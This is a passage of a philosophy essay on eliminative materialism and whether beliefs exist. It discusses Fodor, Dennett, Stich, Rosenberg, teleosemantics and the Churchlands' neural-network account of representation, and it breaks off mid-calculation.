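Suppose the woman's brain contains a symbol of the form IF A THEN B, which means that if it rains she will need an umbrella. The forecast adds the symbol A, which means that it will rain. A mechanism in her brain could add the symbol B whenever it finds two symbols with these shapes. It would not need their meanings, just as a vending machine needs only a coin's size and weight. Yet if the first two symbols are true, the one it adds is true as well. Her thoughts would then follow one another in a way that makes sense, although only the physical features of the symbols cause each step. *Does Semantics Run the Psyche* (2015) summarises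 the idea as attitudes causing behaviour through a syntactic structure that reflects their content.

If Fodor was right, folk psychology would reduce fairly smoothly to a computational psychology, and beliefs would keep their contents and effects. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Jerry A. Fodor* explains that he was a functionalist, so on his view folk psychology would not reduce to neuroscience.

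### Whoever can think that John loves Mary

Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist, gave the best-known argument for the language of thought in 1988. They observed that the ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think others. *Some Remarks on Jerry Fodor's Arguments for a Language of Thought* reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

- Anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John".
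- To understand a sentence is to grasp the thought that it standardly expresses.
- So anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
- The best explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in a different order.

Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity. A tourist who has memorised phrasebook sentences lacks it. He may know how to say that the station is behind the church but not that the church is behind the station. If each thought were a single unstructured item, people's thinking could have gaps like this everywhere, and it doesn't seem to. Combining parts also reduces the number of symbols needed. Someone with symbols for 100 people and 10 relations between them could form 100 × 10 × 100, or 100,000, thoughts from 110 symbols.

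They directed the argument at connectionists, who model the mind with networks of simple units. McLaughlin (2009) describes the challenge as a dilemma in *Systematicity redux*. If connectionists can't explain systematicity, their theory of the mind is inadequate. If they explain it by building a language of thought out of network units, they have shown how the brain might run Fodor's system but haven't offered an alternative to it.

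A third possibility is that thoughts are structured like maps, which also have parts that can be rearranged. Anyone who can draw a map with John's house north of Mary's can draw one with Mary's house north of John's. The map has a part for each house but no part that means "north of". So systematicity is good evidence that thoughts have structure, but weaker evidence that they are sentences.

The Churchlands can add that Fodor mistook the structure of speech for the structure of thought. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett makes a related point with a joke about a customer who orders baked beans and is asked how many. The customer had no particular number in mind. People often have to put their wishes and opinions into words, and the words are usually more definite than whatever lay behind them. Anyone who studies only the words may conclude that the brain is full of equally definite sentences.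 Dennett still thought in 1981 that some version of the language of thought would probably prove correct, though he noted that the argument for it was just that nobody had found another way for a finite brain to cope with so many possible situations.

Stephen Stich raised a different problem in 1983. If the mechanisms in the brain respond only to the shapes of symbols, psychologists could describe those shapes and ignore what the symbols mean. This might even work better, because content is sometimes impossible to assign. Stich described Mrs T, an elderly woman with severe memory loss who said that President McKinley had been assassinated but could not say whether he was dead. It seems wrong either to say that she believed he had been assassinated or to deny it. A psychologist could still describe the sentence she had retained and the connections it had lost. But according to the Stanford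 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stich recognised that this would not prove that there are no beliefs. Beliefs might be like weeds, which are real even though they are not a useful category for science.

Fodor's defence therefore gives eliminativists a specific claim to attack. Patricia Churchland argued in 1986 that nothing in the brain looks remotely like a sentence. Pylyshyn had already argued that nobody would find a computer's symbols by inspecting its wiring either, so the lack of resemblance proves little by itself. But if the hypothesis is false at every level of description, beliefs as Fodor understood them don't exist.

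### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett's defence doesn't depend on what neuroscientists find in the brain. Suppose someone playing against a chess computer wants to predict its next move. He could treat it as a physical object and calculate every change of voltage in its circuits from the laws of physics. Dennett calls this the physical stance. It would always work in principle, but the calculation would take far longer than the game.

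The player could instead take the design stance, which means assuming that the machine works as its designers intended. If he has read the program, he can follow its instructions to work out the machine's move without knowing what the circuits are made of. This is quicker than taking the physical stance but riskier, because the machine may be damaged, in which case only the physical stance will help.

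The intentional stance is quicker still. The player assumes that the computer knows where the pieces are and wants to win, then works out what it ought to do. In Dennett's example, the player predicts that the computer will not take a knight because it knows that doing so would eventually lose it a rook. The player may not be able to predict the exact move, but he can usually rule out most of the legal ones.

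People take the same stance towards one another nearly all the time, assuming that others believe most of the relevant truths they have been in a position to learn, want what is good for them, and act accordingly. Dennett's radical claim is that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in great detail is a believer, and that there is nothing more to having beliefs.

That seems to make far too many things believers. Dennett considered the lectern he was speaking from. One could predict that it will stay put by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. He replied that this supposition doesn't help anyone predict the lectern, since everyone already knew it would stay put. *Dennett and the Intentional Stance* explains that this reply invites another objection. If the woman is a believer only because nobody can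 predict her by physics, then to an observer clever enough to do so, she would be no more a believer than the lectern.

### What the Martian would miss

Dennett answered with a story about Martians who can predict people by physics alone. One of them watches a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and correctly predicts every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But the broker could have placed the order in countless other ways, such as dialling with another finger or using different words, with much the same effect on the market. If the Martian doesn't see this, he has missed something real about the broker.

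Dennett then imagined a contest between a Martian and a human. They watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. She says the caller is coming home within the hour with the boss, and asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after tracking an enormous number of particles, including those involved as the car brakes at a junction and narrowly avoids a collision. The Martian can't understand how the human made the prediction with so little information.

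The human succeeded because people's plans survive many small disturbances. A red light or a closed shop would have changed the driver's movements, but he would probably still have arrived with a bottle. This regularity exists whether or not anyone takes the intentional stance. Dennett says people are free to choose the stance, but whether it works is an objective matter.

### Nine hundred dots

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett used a compression test to make the idea of a real pattern more exact. He printed frames of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternated ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, which produced five black bars. He then changed some of the dots at random. By his test, a frame contains a real pattern if some exact description of it is shorter than a list of every dot.

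Listing every dot takes 900 bits, one for each. Suppose describing the bars takes 40 bits. If 1% of the dots are wrong, there are nine exceptions. Ten bits are enough to pick out any one of 900 dots, so listing the exceptions takes at most another 90 bits, and the whole description takes at most 130 bits instead of 900.

With 90 exceptions, naming them one at a time would use up the entire saving. A better method is to number all the possible sets of 90 dots and give the number of the right set, which takes about 418 bits. Another ten bits are needed to state how many exceptions there are. The totals are then roughly as follows:

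| Wrong dots | Bits needed using the bars | Bits needed to list every dot |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (1%) | 120 | 900 |
| 90 (10%) | 470 | 900 |
| 225 (25%) | 775 | 900 |
| 450 (50%) | 945 | 900 |

The bars are still a real pattern when a quarter of the dots are wrong. When half are wrong, the frame looks like random specks, and mentioning the bars only makes the description longer.

Folk psychology may be like describing a noisy frame as bars. It makes many mistakes but still saves a lot of work. Dennett illustrated how much with the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on or stays on, and every other cell goes off. Anyone can use this rule to predict the grid's whole future.

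In principle, these cells could form a computer that plays chess. The grid would need about ten trillion cells. Someone who applied the rule would have to calculate their states through hundreds of thousands of steps to find the next move. Someone who realised that the cells were playing chess could think about the board and make a good guess in a minute. The chess player exists even though the rule accounts for everything the cells do.

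On Dennett's view, even a complete and accurate theory of the brain would not be enough to eliminate beliefs. He allowed that neuroscientists might find a much better pattern, as Paul Churchland predicted, but pointed out that more accurate descriptions usually take more effort to use. Engineers still rely on Newton's mechanics for most purposes, although Einstein's is more accurate.

An eliminativist can reply that false theories pass the compression test too. Ptolemy's astronomy summarised thousands of planetary observations with a few dozen circles. The regularities were real, but the crystal spheres that later astronomers thought carried the planets did not exist. Perhaps folk psychology similarly captures real regularities in human behaviour, even though beliefs do not exist.

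This is a good reply to anyone who, like Fodor, infers hidden states from successful predictions. It has less force against Dennett, who thinks that to have a belief is just to behave, and be disposed to behave, in accordance with such a pattern, so there is nothing further that might turn out to be missing. He and Churchland therefore disagree more about what the word "belief" means than about the brain.

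The test is rather loose, and Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how far it commits Dennett to realism. Millhouse proposes asking how hard it is to interpret a physical system as an instance of the pattern. A short computer program could interpret a good instance. This would rule out a claim to have found a game of chess in falling leaves if the interpretation needed a codebook as long as the game.

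### Whether a pattern can cause anything

People also use folk psychology to explain actions, as when they say that the woman took her umbrella because she believed it would rain. Some readers of a draft of Dennett's article concluded that on his view beliefs cause nothing. Dennett denied this and gave the example of a restaurant with a "Free Lunch" sign in its window. The sign attracts more people in New York than in Tokyo, where fewer can read it. Changing its message will affect the size of the crowd much more than changing the colour of the letters. If causes are what experimenters find by varying one thing and seeing whether another changes, the belief that lunch is free is a cause.

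One might still object that neurons alone move people's legs. Jackson and Pettit compare this case to water boiling in a sealed flask until the glass cracks. A particular molecule struck the glass at the weak point, but if it had missed, another would very likely have cracked the glass soon afterwards. The boiling explains the crack because it ensured that some molecule would cause it. The woman's belief may explain her action in the same way. If she had heard the forecast on the radio instead of reading it in the newspaper, somewhat different neurons would have fired, but she would still have taken the umbrella.

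This gives belief less causal power than Fodor wanted, but probably as much as her friend's explanation needs. Dennett's view has a more awkward consequence. He imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who attribute different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Over many years, their predictions of her behaviour are right equally often, though not on the same occasions. Dennett holds that there may be no fact about which of them has described her real beliefs. If so, it is hard to see how a belief that only Brown attributes to her could have caused anything.

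He thinks such ties are very unlikely in practice for creatures as complicated as people. They are most likely in cases where folk psychologists already hesitate, such as self-deception or Mrs T's memory of McKinley. Predicting what the woman with the umbrella will do requires taking into account her belief that it will rain.

### Imagining instead of theorising

Stich and Ravenscroft (1994) separate several claims in the eliminativist's case. The first is that "belief" and "desire" are terms of a commonsense theory. Fodor accepted this, but Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman, who developed the simulation theory in the 1980s, rejected it. They argued that people mostly predict others by imagining themselves in the same situation and seeing what they would decide. Similarly, an engineer can find out how a wing will behave by testing a model in a wind tunnel, without knowing much aerodynamics.

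Goldman used a story by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about two men who reach an airport half an hour after their flights were due to leave. One learns that his flight left on time, and the other that his was delayed and left only five minutes ago. When people were asked which man was more upset, 96% chose the second. Probably few of them had ever learned a law about near misses and disappointment. More plausibly, they imagined missing each flight and noticed how it felt.

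Goldman thought that people then recognise their imagined state by introspection and attribute it to the other person. Gordon thought that they don't need introspection. On his account, I find out whether I believe that it will rain by looking at the sky and asking whether it will rain. I find out what the woman believes by asking the same question while imagining that I am in her position.

Simulation can't be the whole explanation, because people sometimes fail to predict what they would do. In 1975 Ellen Langer reported an experiment in which office workers bought lottery tickets for a dollar. Those who had chosen their own ticket wanted an average of $8.67 to sell it, while those who had been handed one wanted $1.96. Stich and Shaun Nichols argued that people who hear about this experiment don't expect the difference, although they would if they used their own decision-making to predict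 it. Defenders of simulation answer that someone who merely hears about the experiment hasn't imagined it fully enough.

Eliminativism survives even if simulation theorists are mostly right, because it needs only a shared concept of belief, not a theory. Someone who imagines being in the woman's place still concludes that she believes it will rain. However he reached that conclusion, it is false if nothing fits his concept of belief.

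Simulation also weakens Fodor's argument. If people predict one another well because their brains are alike, their predictions would succeed whether or not brains contain beliefs. In the same way, an engineer with a false theory of air can still get the right answer from a wind tunnel.

### Training people to be predictable

Victoria McGeer and Tadeusz Zawidzki think people also make one another easier to predict. When the woman says she believes it will rain, she gives her friend a right to expect certain things of her. If she then proposes a picnic, he will ask why, and she will have to change her plans or take back what she said. Adults train children this way from an early age, for example by telling a child who pushes someone, "You knew that would hurt." After years of practice, most people act roughly as someone with their professed beliefs and desires should. Two strangers who agree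 to meet under a station clock can predict each other largely because each has promised to be there. Zawidzki calls this mindshaping and argues that people could not read one another's minds so well without it.

There is some evidence that describing people can change them. In a study published in 1975, Richard Miller and his colleagues had one class of schoolchildren told repeatedly that they were tidy, and another that they ought to be. The first class dropped less litter afterwards, and the effect lasted longer. But tidiness is a habit, and the study doesn't show that adults can give a child a belief about the weather by saying that he has it.

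On this view, it is a mistake to judge folk psychology only by how well it describes brains as they were before training. It doesn't explain sleep, but neither does the practice of making promises, and that would be no objection to either. An eliminativist can still ask whether the training produces beliefs or only people who behave as if they had them. Only some practices create what they describe. Pieces of paper are money because people treat them as money, but treating a woman as a witch has never given anyone magical powers. Belief is like money if believing something means being committed to acting and speaking in certain ways. But if it means having a particular kind of hidden inner cause, no amount of training could guarantee that people have beliefs.

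### What children in different cultures learn

If the concept of belief were one culture's theory, as phlogiston was one period's chemistry, we might expect some societies to lack it. Psychologists have looked for the concept by testing whether children understand that someone can be wrong. In one common test, a child finds that a sweets box contains pencils and has to say what a newcomer will think is inside. Three-year-olds usually say pencils, while older children usually say sweets.

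In 1991 Jeremy Avis and Paul Harris reported a version of this test with Baka children in Cameroon, whose families lived mainly by hunting and gathering. A man put mango kernels in a bowl and left, and the child helped hide them somewhere else. Most of the older children, who were about five, predicted that he would look in the bowl. Tara Callaghan and colleagues found in 2005 that most five-year-olds in Canada, India, Peru, Samoa and Thailand passed a similar test.

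The timing varies more than these results suggest. In a larger study in Samoa, published in 2013, Andreas Mayer and Birgit Träuble found that most children didn't pass until they were about eight, and many older ones still failed. Deaf children whose hearing parents don't sign fluently are often late too, which suggests that conversation matters. Adults also differ in how they use the concept. In a 1998 review, Angeline Lillard described the Lohorung of Nepal, who talk about beliefs and desires but give them a smaller part in explaining behaviour, much of which they attribute to spirits and ancestors.

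These findings suggest that children almost everywhere acquire something like the concept of belief, with help from the people around them. People would then find the concept very hard to give up, which makes Churchland's story of a society that drops it within two generations less likely. But the fact that a concept is widespread doesn't show that it is accurate, since mistakes in folk physics are widespread too.

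### How little the friend's explanation claims

Each of these replies assumes that the ordinary concept of belief is so demanding that nothing might satisfy it. George Graham and Terence Horgan challenged this assumption in 1991. They called their view of folk psychology austere because they thought its users claim very little about how the brain works. On this view, someone who says that a woman believed it would rain is not saying that her brain contains a sentence. Gall (2014) goes further in *Commonsense Psychology*, arguing that it is a mistake to interpret everyday explanations as claims about inner states that cause actions.

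Horgan and Graham's evidence was how people use the word "believe". Nobody asks for a brain scan before saying a friend believes something, and most people would keep saying it whatever the scan showed. If surgeons discovered that the brain works with the four- or five-dimensional solids Churchland imagined, the woman's friend would be surprised, but he wouldn't conclude that she had taken her umbrella for no reason.

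An eliminativist can answer that people once recognised demonic possession by behaviour alone, but the concept of a demon still required an evil spirit, so the way people apply a word doesn't always reveal everything they mean by it. The comparison is fair, but few people have ever thought that a belief is an inner sentence, as they thought that a demon was a spirit. The eliminativist might add that people's opinions about imaginary brain scans come from the theory she wants to replace, and that they would judge differently once they had a better one. That is possible, but a prediction about how people will come to use a word doesn't show that they have been wrong so far.

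Having beliefs takes more than behaving in the right way. Christopher Peacocke imagined a human body whose movements are all controlled by radio from a computer on Mars. The body might take an umbrella on cloudy mornings and talk sensibly about the forecast, but most people would deny that it believed anything. So when the friend explains what the woman did, he assumes at least that her behaviour comes from internal states of her own that respond to the world and to one another. Jackson and Pettit accept an assumption of this kind, since they define beliefs by their causal roles. It could turn out to be false, but what neuroscientists have learned about the brain suggests that it is true. An eliminativist who accepts this reading can still deny that there are sentences in the head without contradicting the friend.

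## Whether the loss of purposes in nature takes thoughts with it

Even on the austere reading of folk psychology, the friend assumes that the woman with the umbrella was in some state that was about rain. Alex Rosenberg, an American philosopher of science, rejects even this assumption. He thinks no state of anyone's brain is about anything, and he bases this view partly on the history of how purposes were removed from physics and biology. His main opponents start from the same history, but they hold that Darwin explained what natural purposes are, and that such purposes allow a brain state to be about something and to be wrong.

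### Why neurons could not be about Paris

Rosenberg presented the argument in a popular book, *The Atheist's Guide to Reality* (2011), and defended it in a paper called "Eliminativism without Tears". It runs roughly as follows:

- Physics fixes all the facts, and there are no purposes in physics.
- Natural selection produces only the appearance of purpose. Variation is blind, and the environment removes the variants that do badly.
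- A thought could only be a state of the brain, which is a physical thing that selection has shaped.
- Nothing in physics or in selection makes one physical thing be about another.
- So no thought is about anything, and nobody has plans or purposes, since these require thoughts about the future.

Rosenberg fully accepts the last step. In a passage quoted in *A Guide to Reality, Part 13*, he writes that science makes us deny "that we have any purposes at all".

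The argument depends mostly on the step about one physical thing being about another. Suppose certain neurons are active when someone thinks about Paris. They don't look like Paris, so they are not about it in the way a photograph might be. A red octagon means "stop" only because drivers interpret it that way. If the neurons are a symbol for Paris in the same way, some other neurons would have to interpret them as being about Paris. To do that, those other neurons would have to be about Paris themselves, so they would need an interpreter too.

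This shows that interpretation can't be the source of all content. A state might still get its content in some other way, for instance from its function, or what it is for. Rosenberg can't dismiss that idea by denying that anything in nature has a function, because he and Karen Neander defended the selected-effects account of functions against the charge of circularity in a 2012 paper, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. He needs the narrower claim that a function can't give a state content.

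The Churchlands argued for eliminativism from the failures of folk psychology, so their case would weaken if psychologists made it much better at explaining memory and learning. Rosenberg's case wouldn't weaken, because he thinks that nothing in a brain could have the content that beliefs are supposed to have. In *How to be an Eliminativist*, Rosenberg (2022) repeats the complaint that folk psychology hasn't improved in thousands of years, but he thinks neuroscientists have since moved the dispute from philosophy to experiment. His conclusion is also more sweeping than the Churchlands', since they think that brains represent the world, though not in sentences.

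In *How History Gets Things Wrong* (2018), Rosenberg applied the argument to historians. He argues that if a historian explains a war by what a king believed and wanted, the explanation is false however good the archives are. Imaz-Sheinbaum and Roth (2020) point out in *The End of Histories* that he wants such explanations to end and doesn't propose a more scientific kind of narrative history to replace them. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks people find such stories compelling because evolution has entrenched the habit of telling them.

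### What place cells show

The research Rosenberg relies on began with a patient known as HM. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of HM's hippocampus to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he could learn new skills but could hardly form new memories of facts or events. Eric Kandel later worked out, mostly in sea slugs, how nerve cells store what an animal learns. Short-term learning changes the strength of existing connections between cells, and long-term learning switches on genes that help build new ones. In New Humanist (2018), Rosenberg emphasised that all animals with neurons use basically the same molecular processes.

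John O'Keefe discovered place cells in the rat's hippocampus, each of which fires when the rat is in a particular place. May-Britt and Edvard Moser found grid cells in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, each of which fires at many spots that form a regular triangular pattern. Rosenberg points out that all these cells send the same kind of electrical pulse. All that varies is which cells fire, in what order and how strongly. By recording them, a neuroscientist can tell where the rat is and predict which path it will take. Rosenberg concludes that these processes "do exactly what beliefs do for the subject, without being anything like beliefs".

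He extends this to people because human brains contain the same kinds of cell in much the same arrangement. (He compares 86 billion neurons in a human brain with 21 million in a rat's, but the second figure seems to be for the rat's cortex alone. The whole rat brain has about 200 million.)

His conclusion concedes a lot, since for a functionalist a state that does exactly what a belief does is a belief. The fact that the pulses are all alike also proves little. A hotel switchboard may have a row of identical lamps, each wired to a different room, and the clerk can tell who is calling by which lamp is lit. Rosenberg can fairly object that the brain has no clerk, but this repeats the argument about Paris and does not rely on the experiments.

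To predict the rat's path from a record of its cells, a researcher also has to know how the cells relate to places outside the rat's head. To learn that a cell fires for the left arm of a maze, someone must have recorded it while the rat was there. In another room the same cells may fire at different places, and the researcher has to start again.

A rat's place cells can also fire as if it were somewhere else. In 1987 O'Keefe and Andrew Speakman trained rats to find food in one arm of a cross-shaped maze by using objects around the maze, and then took the objects away. When a rat went to the wrong arm, its place cells tended to fire as they would have if that arm had been the right one. We would naturally say that the rat was mistaken about where it was.

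Neuroscientists do call such cells representations, but Rosenberg thinks the word misleads them. He accepts the philosopher Nicholas Shea's analysis of how they use it. On Shea's account, a part of the brain represents something if the part correlates with that thing, or if relations among several parts match relations among things outside. The animal must also use the correlation or match to do a job that selection, learning or survival has stabilised. Shea set aside consciousness, sentence-like structure and the giving of reasons to other people in order to explain a simpler kind of representation. Rosenberg treats this as a tacit admission that brains contain nothing like beliefs, but even a simple representation can be incorrect. A blog post, *Rosenberg responds to his critics* (2009), argues that a state may point to an object without stating anything about it, so a brain that stores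 no propositions could still have states that are about things.

The experiments therefore count against the idea that the hippocampus contains sentences. They don't show that the rat's cells aren't about anything, or settle what else goes on in an animal that can talk.

Many people would say they can simply feel that their thoughts are about things. Rosenberg answers with an example that Terence Horgan and John Tienson had used against views like his. Read aloud, "dogs dogs dog dog dogs" sounds like noise until someone explains that "dog" can be a verb meaning to follow. On a second hearing, it means that dogs that other dogs follow also follow dogs. Horgan and Tienson thought the second hearing has a content that the first lacked. Rosenberg thinks the only difference is a new series of mental images. He may be right about the feeling, but a change of imagery doesn't explain how a listener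 who has heard the explanation can also work out that, if the sentence is true, some dogs follow dogs.

### Functions and false alarms

Teleosemantics is the theory that a state gets its content from selected effects, either its own or those of the systems that use it. Its defenders mainly want to explain error. If a state represented whatever caused it, nobody could ever be wrong, because each mistake would change the content to fit. Suppose someone glimpses a small fox in the dark and takes it for a cat. Small foxes as well as cats would then cause the state, so it would mean "cat or small fox", and she would be right.

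Ruth Millikan gives the example of a beaver that slaps its tail on the water when it senses danger, which makes nearby beavers dive. Diving at this signal helped their ancestors only when there was danger, so on her theory the slap means that there is danger at that place and time. If a beaver slaps its tail at a floating log, the others still dive, but the signal is false. The others can respond by diving without interpreting the slap as being about danger, so there is no endless series of interpreters.

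Rosenberg describes such signals without mentioning content. He relies on Brian Skyrms, who used mathematics and computer simulations to show how signals could evolve in creatures as simple as microbes. In a simple case, danger and safety are equally likely. One creature can send either of two signals, and another can either hide or feed. At first both act at random, so the second does the right thing half the time. If each tends to repeat whatever worked, the first will come to send one of the signals when there is danger, and the second will come to hide when it receives that signal. The signal then raises the probability of danger from 0.5 to nearly 1, and Rosenberg insists that the information it carries is only this change in probability.

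He and Millikan could agree about everything the beavers do. But the slap also makes it more likely that several beavers are about to get wet, and nobody thinks it means that. Millikan can explain why, because the chance of getting wet isn't what made diving worthwhile. If Rosenberg accepts that signals have functions, he can hardly deny that a slap at a log fails to do what slaps are for. He can still doubt that functions are definite enough to give a signal one content rather than another.

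Fred Dretske noticed this difficulty in bacteria. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the earth's magnetic field and so guide them down to sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. Someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead them up into water with more oxygen, where they die. This looks like a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they still do correctly.

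### The frog and the pellet

The frog has become the standard example. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and three colleagues reported that certain cells in a frog's eye respond strongly to a small dark object moving across its view. In the simplified account philosophers usually give, a detector in the frog's visual system fires when such an object passes, and the frog shoots out its tongue. In a pond the object is usually a fly, but the frog will also snap at a pellet in a laboratory.

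Whether the frog has made a mistake depends on what the firing represents:

| What sets off the detector | If it means "fly" | If it means "frog food" | If it means "small, dark, moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | correct | correct | correct |
| An edible beetle | mistaken | correct | correct |
| A pellet | mistaken | mistaken | correct |
| An experimenter's hand, after damage to the frog's brain | mistaken | mistaken | mistaken |

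Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't settle whether a frog's detector is for detecting flies or for detecting small dark moving things. Suppose that all the small dark moving things in the ponds where frogs evolved were flies. A frog that snapped at flies and a frog that snapped at small dark moving things would have snapped on the same occasions and left the same number of young. We can describe the detector's function either way. But if its content depends on which description we choose, the content comes from us and not from nature.

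The usual reply is that selection depends on causes as well as on what happens together, which is why the heart's function is to pump blood and not to make a thumping sound. This settles many cases but not the frog's. The detector helped ancestral frogs because it responded to small dark moving things and those things were food. Both facts are part of the same causal chain. Neander gave the example of an antelope gene that changes the shape of haemoglobin. The new shape lets the blood take up more oxygen, so the antelope can reach higher ground, eat better grass and resist disease. Selection favoured the gene because of all these effects, and nothing in the causal chain singles out one of them as its function.

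Millikan answers by looking at the system that uses the signal. The function of the frog's tongue and the muscles that work it is to feed the frog. She asks what had to be true for the signal to be useful when this system fed ancestral frogs in the usual way. There had to be food where the frog snapped. So the signal means that there is frog food there, and a frog that snaps at a pellet is mistaken.

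Critics object that the fly also had to be free of disease, and that there could be no crow nearby to eat the frog, yet the signal surely doesn't mean "healthy food with no crow nearby". According to the 2022 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Millikan replies that it could mean this only if the frog's eyes received some sign of disease or crows, which they don't. But they receive no direct sign of nourishment either. They respond to size, darkness and movement, which usually go with food. Millikan would have to explain why that is enough for the signal to mean food, when nothing similar holds for the absence of crows.

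Neander starts from the system that produces the signal and asks what selection favoured it for responding to. The frog's visual system has never been sensitive to nourishment, only to the look of things, and selection can't favour a sensitivity that no frog ever had. So on her account the firing means that something small, dark and moving is there. The system also responds to the pattern of light reaching the eye, but the firing doesn't mean that the light is there, because responding to it was only a means of responding to the object. She therefore counts the brain-damaged frog's snap at a hand as a mistake, but not a frog's snap at a pellet.

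Paul Pietroski invented creatures called the kimu to bring out the difference between Millikan's theory and Neander's. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. They enjoy being in this state, so they climb a hill each morning to see the red sunrise. By luck this takes them away from the snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, and so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory the state means that there are fewer snorf this way, and on Neander's it means that something is red. As a test, Pietroski imagined someone planting a red flag among a crowd of snorf. The kimu would run eagerly to join them, which favours Neander's theory, at least about what the kimu see. Millikan can still ask how, on Neander's theory, a tortoise could ever think that there is food ahead, since no animal can see that a thing is nourishing.

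Neander's answer seems better for vision, because it matches scientists' explanations of how a frog picks out a target. Millikan's better fits explanations of why frogs have tongues that shoot out at all. The two answers may describe different things, the state of the eye and the purpose of the whole reaction, but in that case nobody has shown that a single state has a single content. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Marc Artiga reported an apparent consensus that no proposed solution was convincing, then offered his own. The dispute has continued since, and *Frogs recognize prey* (Withrington 2024) proposed a "causal-behavioral" version of teleosemantics.

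### From frogs to people

Fodor and Rosenberg draw opposite conclusions from the frog example. Fodor was sure that people's thoughts have definite contents, so he concluded that the contents must come from something other than selection. Rosenberg thinks teleosemantics came close to success and is the best account of how brain states guide behaviour. Since it doesn't establish definite contents, he concludes that there are none.

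Some defenders of content accept that the frog's signal is indefinite and deny that this matters. Dennett took this view, and David Papineau thought that content is indeterminate in any creature without separate beliefs and desires. A difference between people and frogs supports these defenders. Someone who mistakes a pellet for a fly can look again, pick it up and say that she saw something small and dark but that it wasn't a fly. She has separate states for how the thing looks and for what it is, and they lead her to do different things. The frog has one state and one response, so there may be no answer to whether that state means "fly" or "small dark thing".

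This answer doesn't explain where the contents of her separate states come from. Selection over many generations can't have favoured thoughts about quarks, or a wish to bury a phone under a magnolia tree. Defenders of teleosemantics say that new thoughts combine older concepts, or that learning selects among brain states within a single life. Millikan adds that a mechanism can pass its function on to new products. Even if an octopus has never been on a patch of sea floor before, the skin pattern it produces there has the function of matching that patch. These replies are promising for concepts that people learn by recognising things, such as a friend's face, but nobody has yet worked them out in detail for a concept such as democracy.

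Donald Davidson's Swampman example raises a different difficulty. Some particles come together by chance to form an exact copy of Davidson. The copy talks just as he did, but it has no history of selection or learning, so on this theory its brain states have no content. Many people find this absurd. Neander and Millikan reply that such intuitions can't settle what content is, just as a liquid could look and taste exactly like water without being water. Their reply is reasonable if the theory succeeds with real animals, but it doesn't show that the theory will succeed.

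### From physics to people

The premise that there are no purposes in physics gives little support to Rosenberg's conclusion. Physicists don't mention hearts or money either, but both exist, because matter can be arranged so that something is a heart or a coin. Physicists gave up the idea that a ray of light bends because of where it will end up, but people's goals never required a later state to cause an earlier one. Even Spinoza thought that people act for ends. To extend his argument from physics to people, Rosenberg also needs the premise that no physical state can represent a future that doesn't yet exist, and the history of physics doesn't establish that.

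Given this history, Rosenberg can fairly demand that anyone who believes in content say what it consists in. Millikan, Dretske and Neander accept the demand but reject his premise that selection can't make one thing be about another. Fodor agreed with him about selection but denied that it is the only natural source of content. Dennett would reject the assumption that a state has content only if there is always a definite fact about which content it has. Rosenberg himself denies that people sometimes think about Paris, which nearly everyone else takes for granted. When critics reply that this denial refutes itself, he accuses them of overconfidence about truth.

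Even if critics showed that a brain state has no single exact content, they would not have shown that it has no content. It may be indefinite whether the frog's signal means "fly" or "food", but it clearly doesn't mean "heron". The word "bald" is similarly indefinite, yet some men are bald. Indeterminacy would justify elimination only if the ordinary concept of belief required perfect precision, but people who use folk psychology already accept cases such as Mrs T's, where no exact content seems right.

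Some evidence bears directly on the dispute. Dretske suggested that a state is about a distant thing, rather than the light or sound coming from it, if the animal can keep learning new ways to detect that thing. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and his colleagues reported a cell in a patient's hippocampus that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. The pictures and the written name have no shape in common, so it is hard to say what the cell responds to without mentioning her. In 2020 Nick Robinson and colleagues used light to activate a few place cells in a mouse as it ran through a virtual corridor. The mouse then behaved more as it normally did at the place where those cells usually fired. The relation between cells and places therefore helps to guide the animal, as it should if the cells represent places.

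Rosenberg can accept both results and say that only the firing had any effect. His view would gain support if neuroscientists learned to predict and explain what animals do, in both new and familiar surroundings, without first finding out what each pattern of firing corresponds to in the world. It would also gain support if the rest of the brain turned out never to use the patterns that correspond to places and people, which would make them by-products like the sound of the heart.

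## Whether networks and brains store separate beliefs

Paul and Patricia Churchland propose that a brain represents things by patterns of activity across many cells, rather than by sentences in the head, and that it learns by changing the strength of the connections between those cells. On this view, eliminativists can also ask whether anything in the brain of the woman with the umbrella is her belief that it will rain, as distinct from everything else she knows.

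### Skies as points in a space

Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, illustrated their account with an artificial network of three layers. Each unit in the first layer passes its level of activity to the middle or "hidden" layer along connections of different strengths, called weights. Each hidden unit adds up what it receives, and the total determines how active it becomes. The output layer does the same with the activity of the hidden layer.

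Suppose that such a network has to tell from a photograph of the morning sky whether it will rain. It has three hidden units, each with an activity between 0 and 1, so any pattern of activity across them is a point in a three-dimensional space, the network's activation space. After training, rainy skies produce points that cluster around (0.9, 0.2, 0.7), and fair skies produce points that cluster around (0.2, 0.8, 0.3). Paul Churchland calls the centre of such a cluster a prototype. A new sky produces the point (0.7, 0.3, 0.6). Its distances from the two prototypes are

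to rainy: √(0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.24

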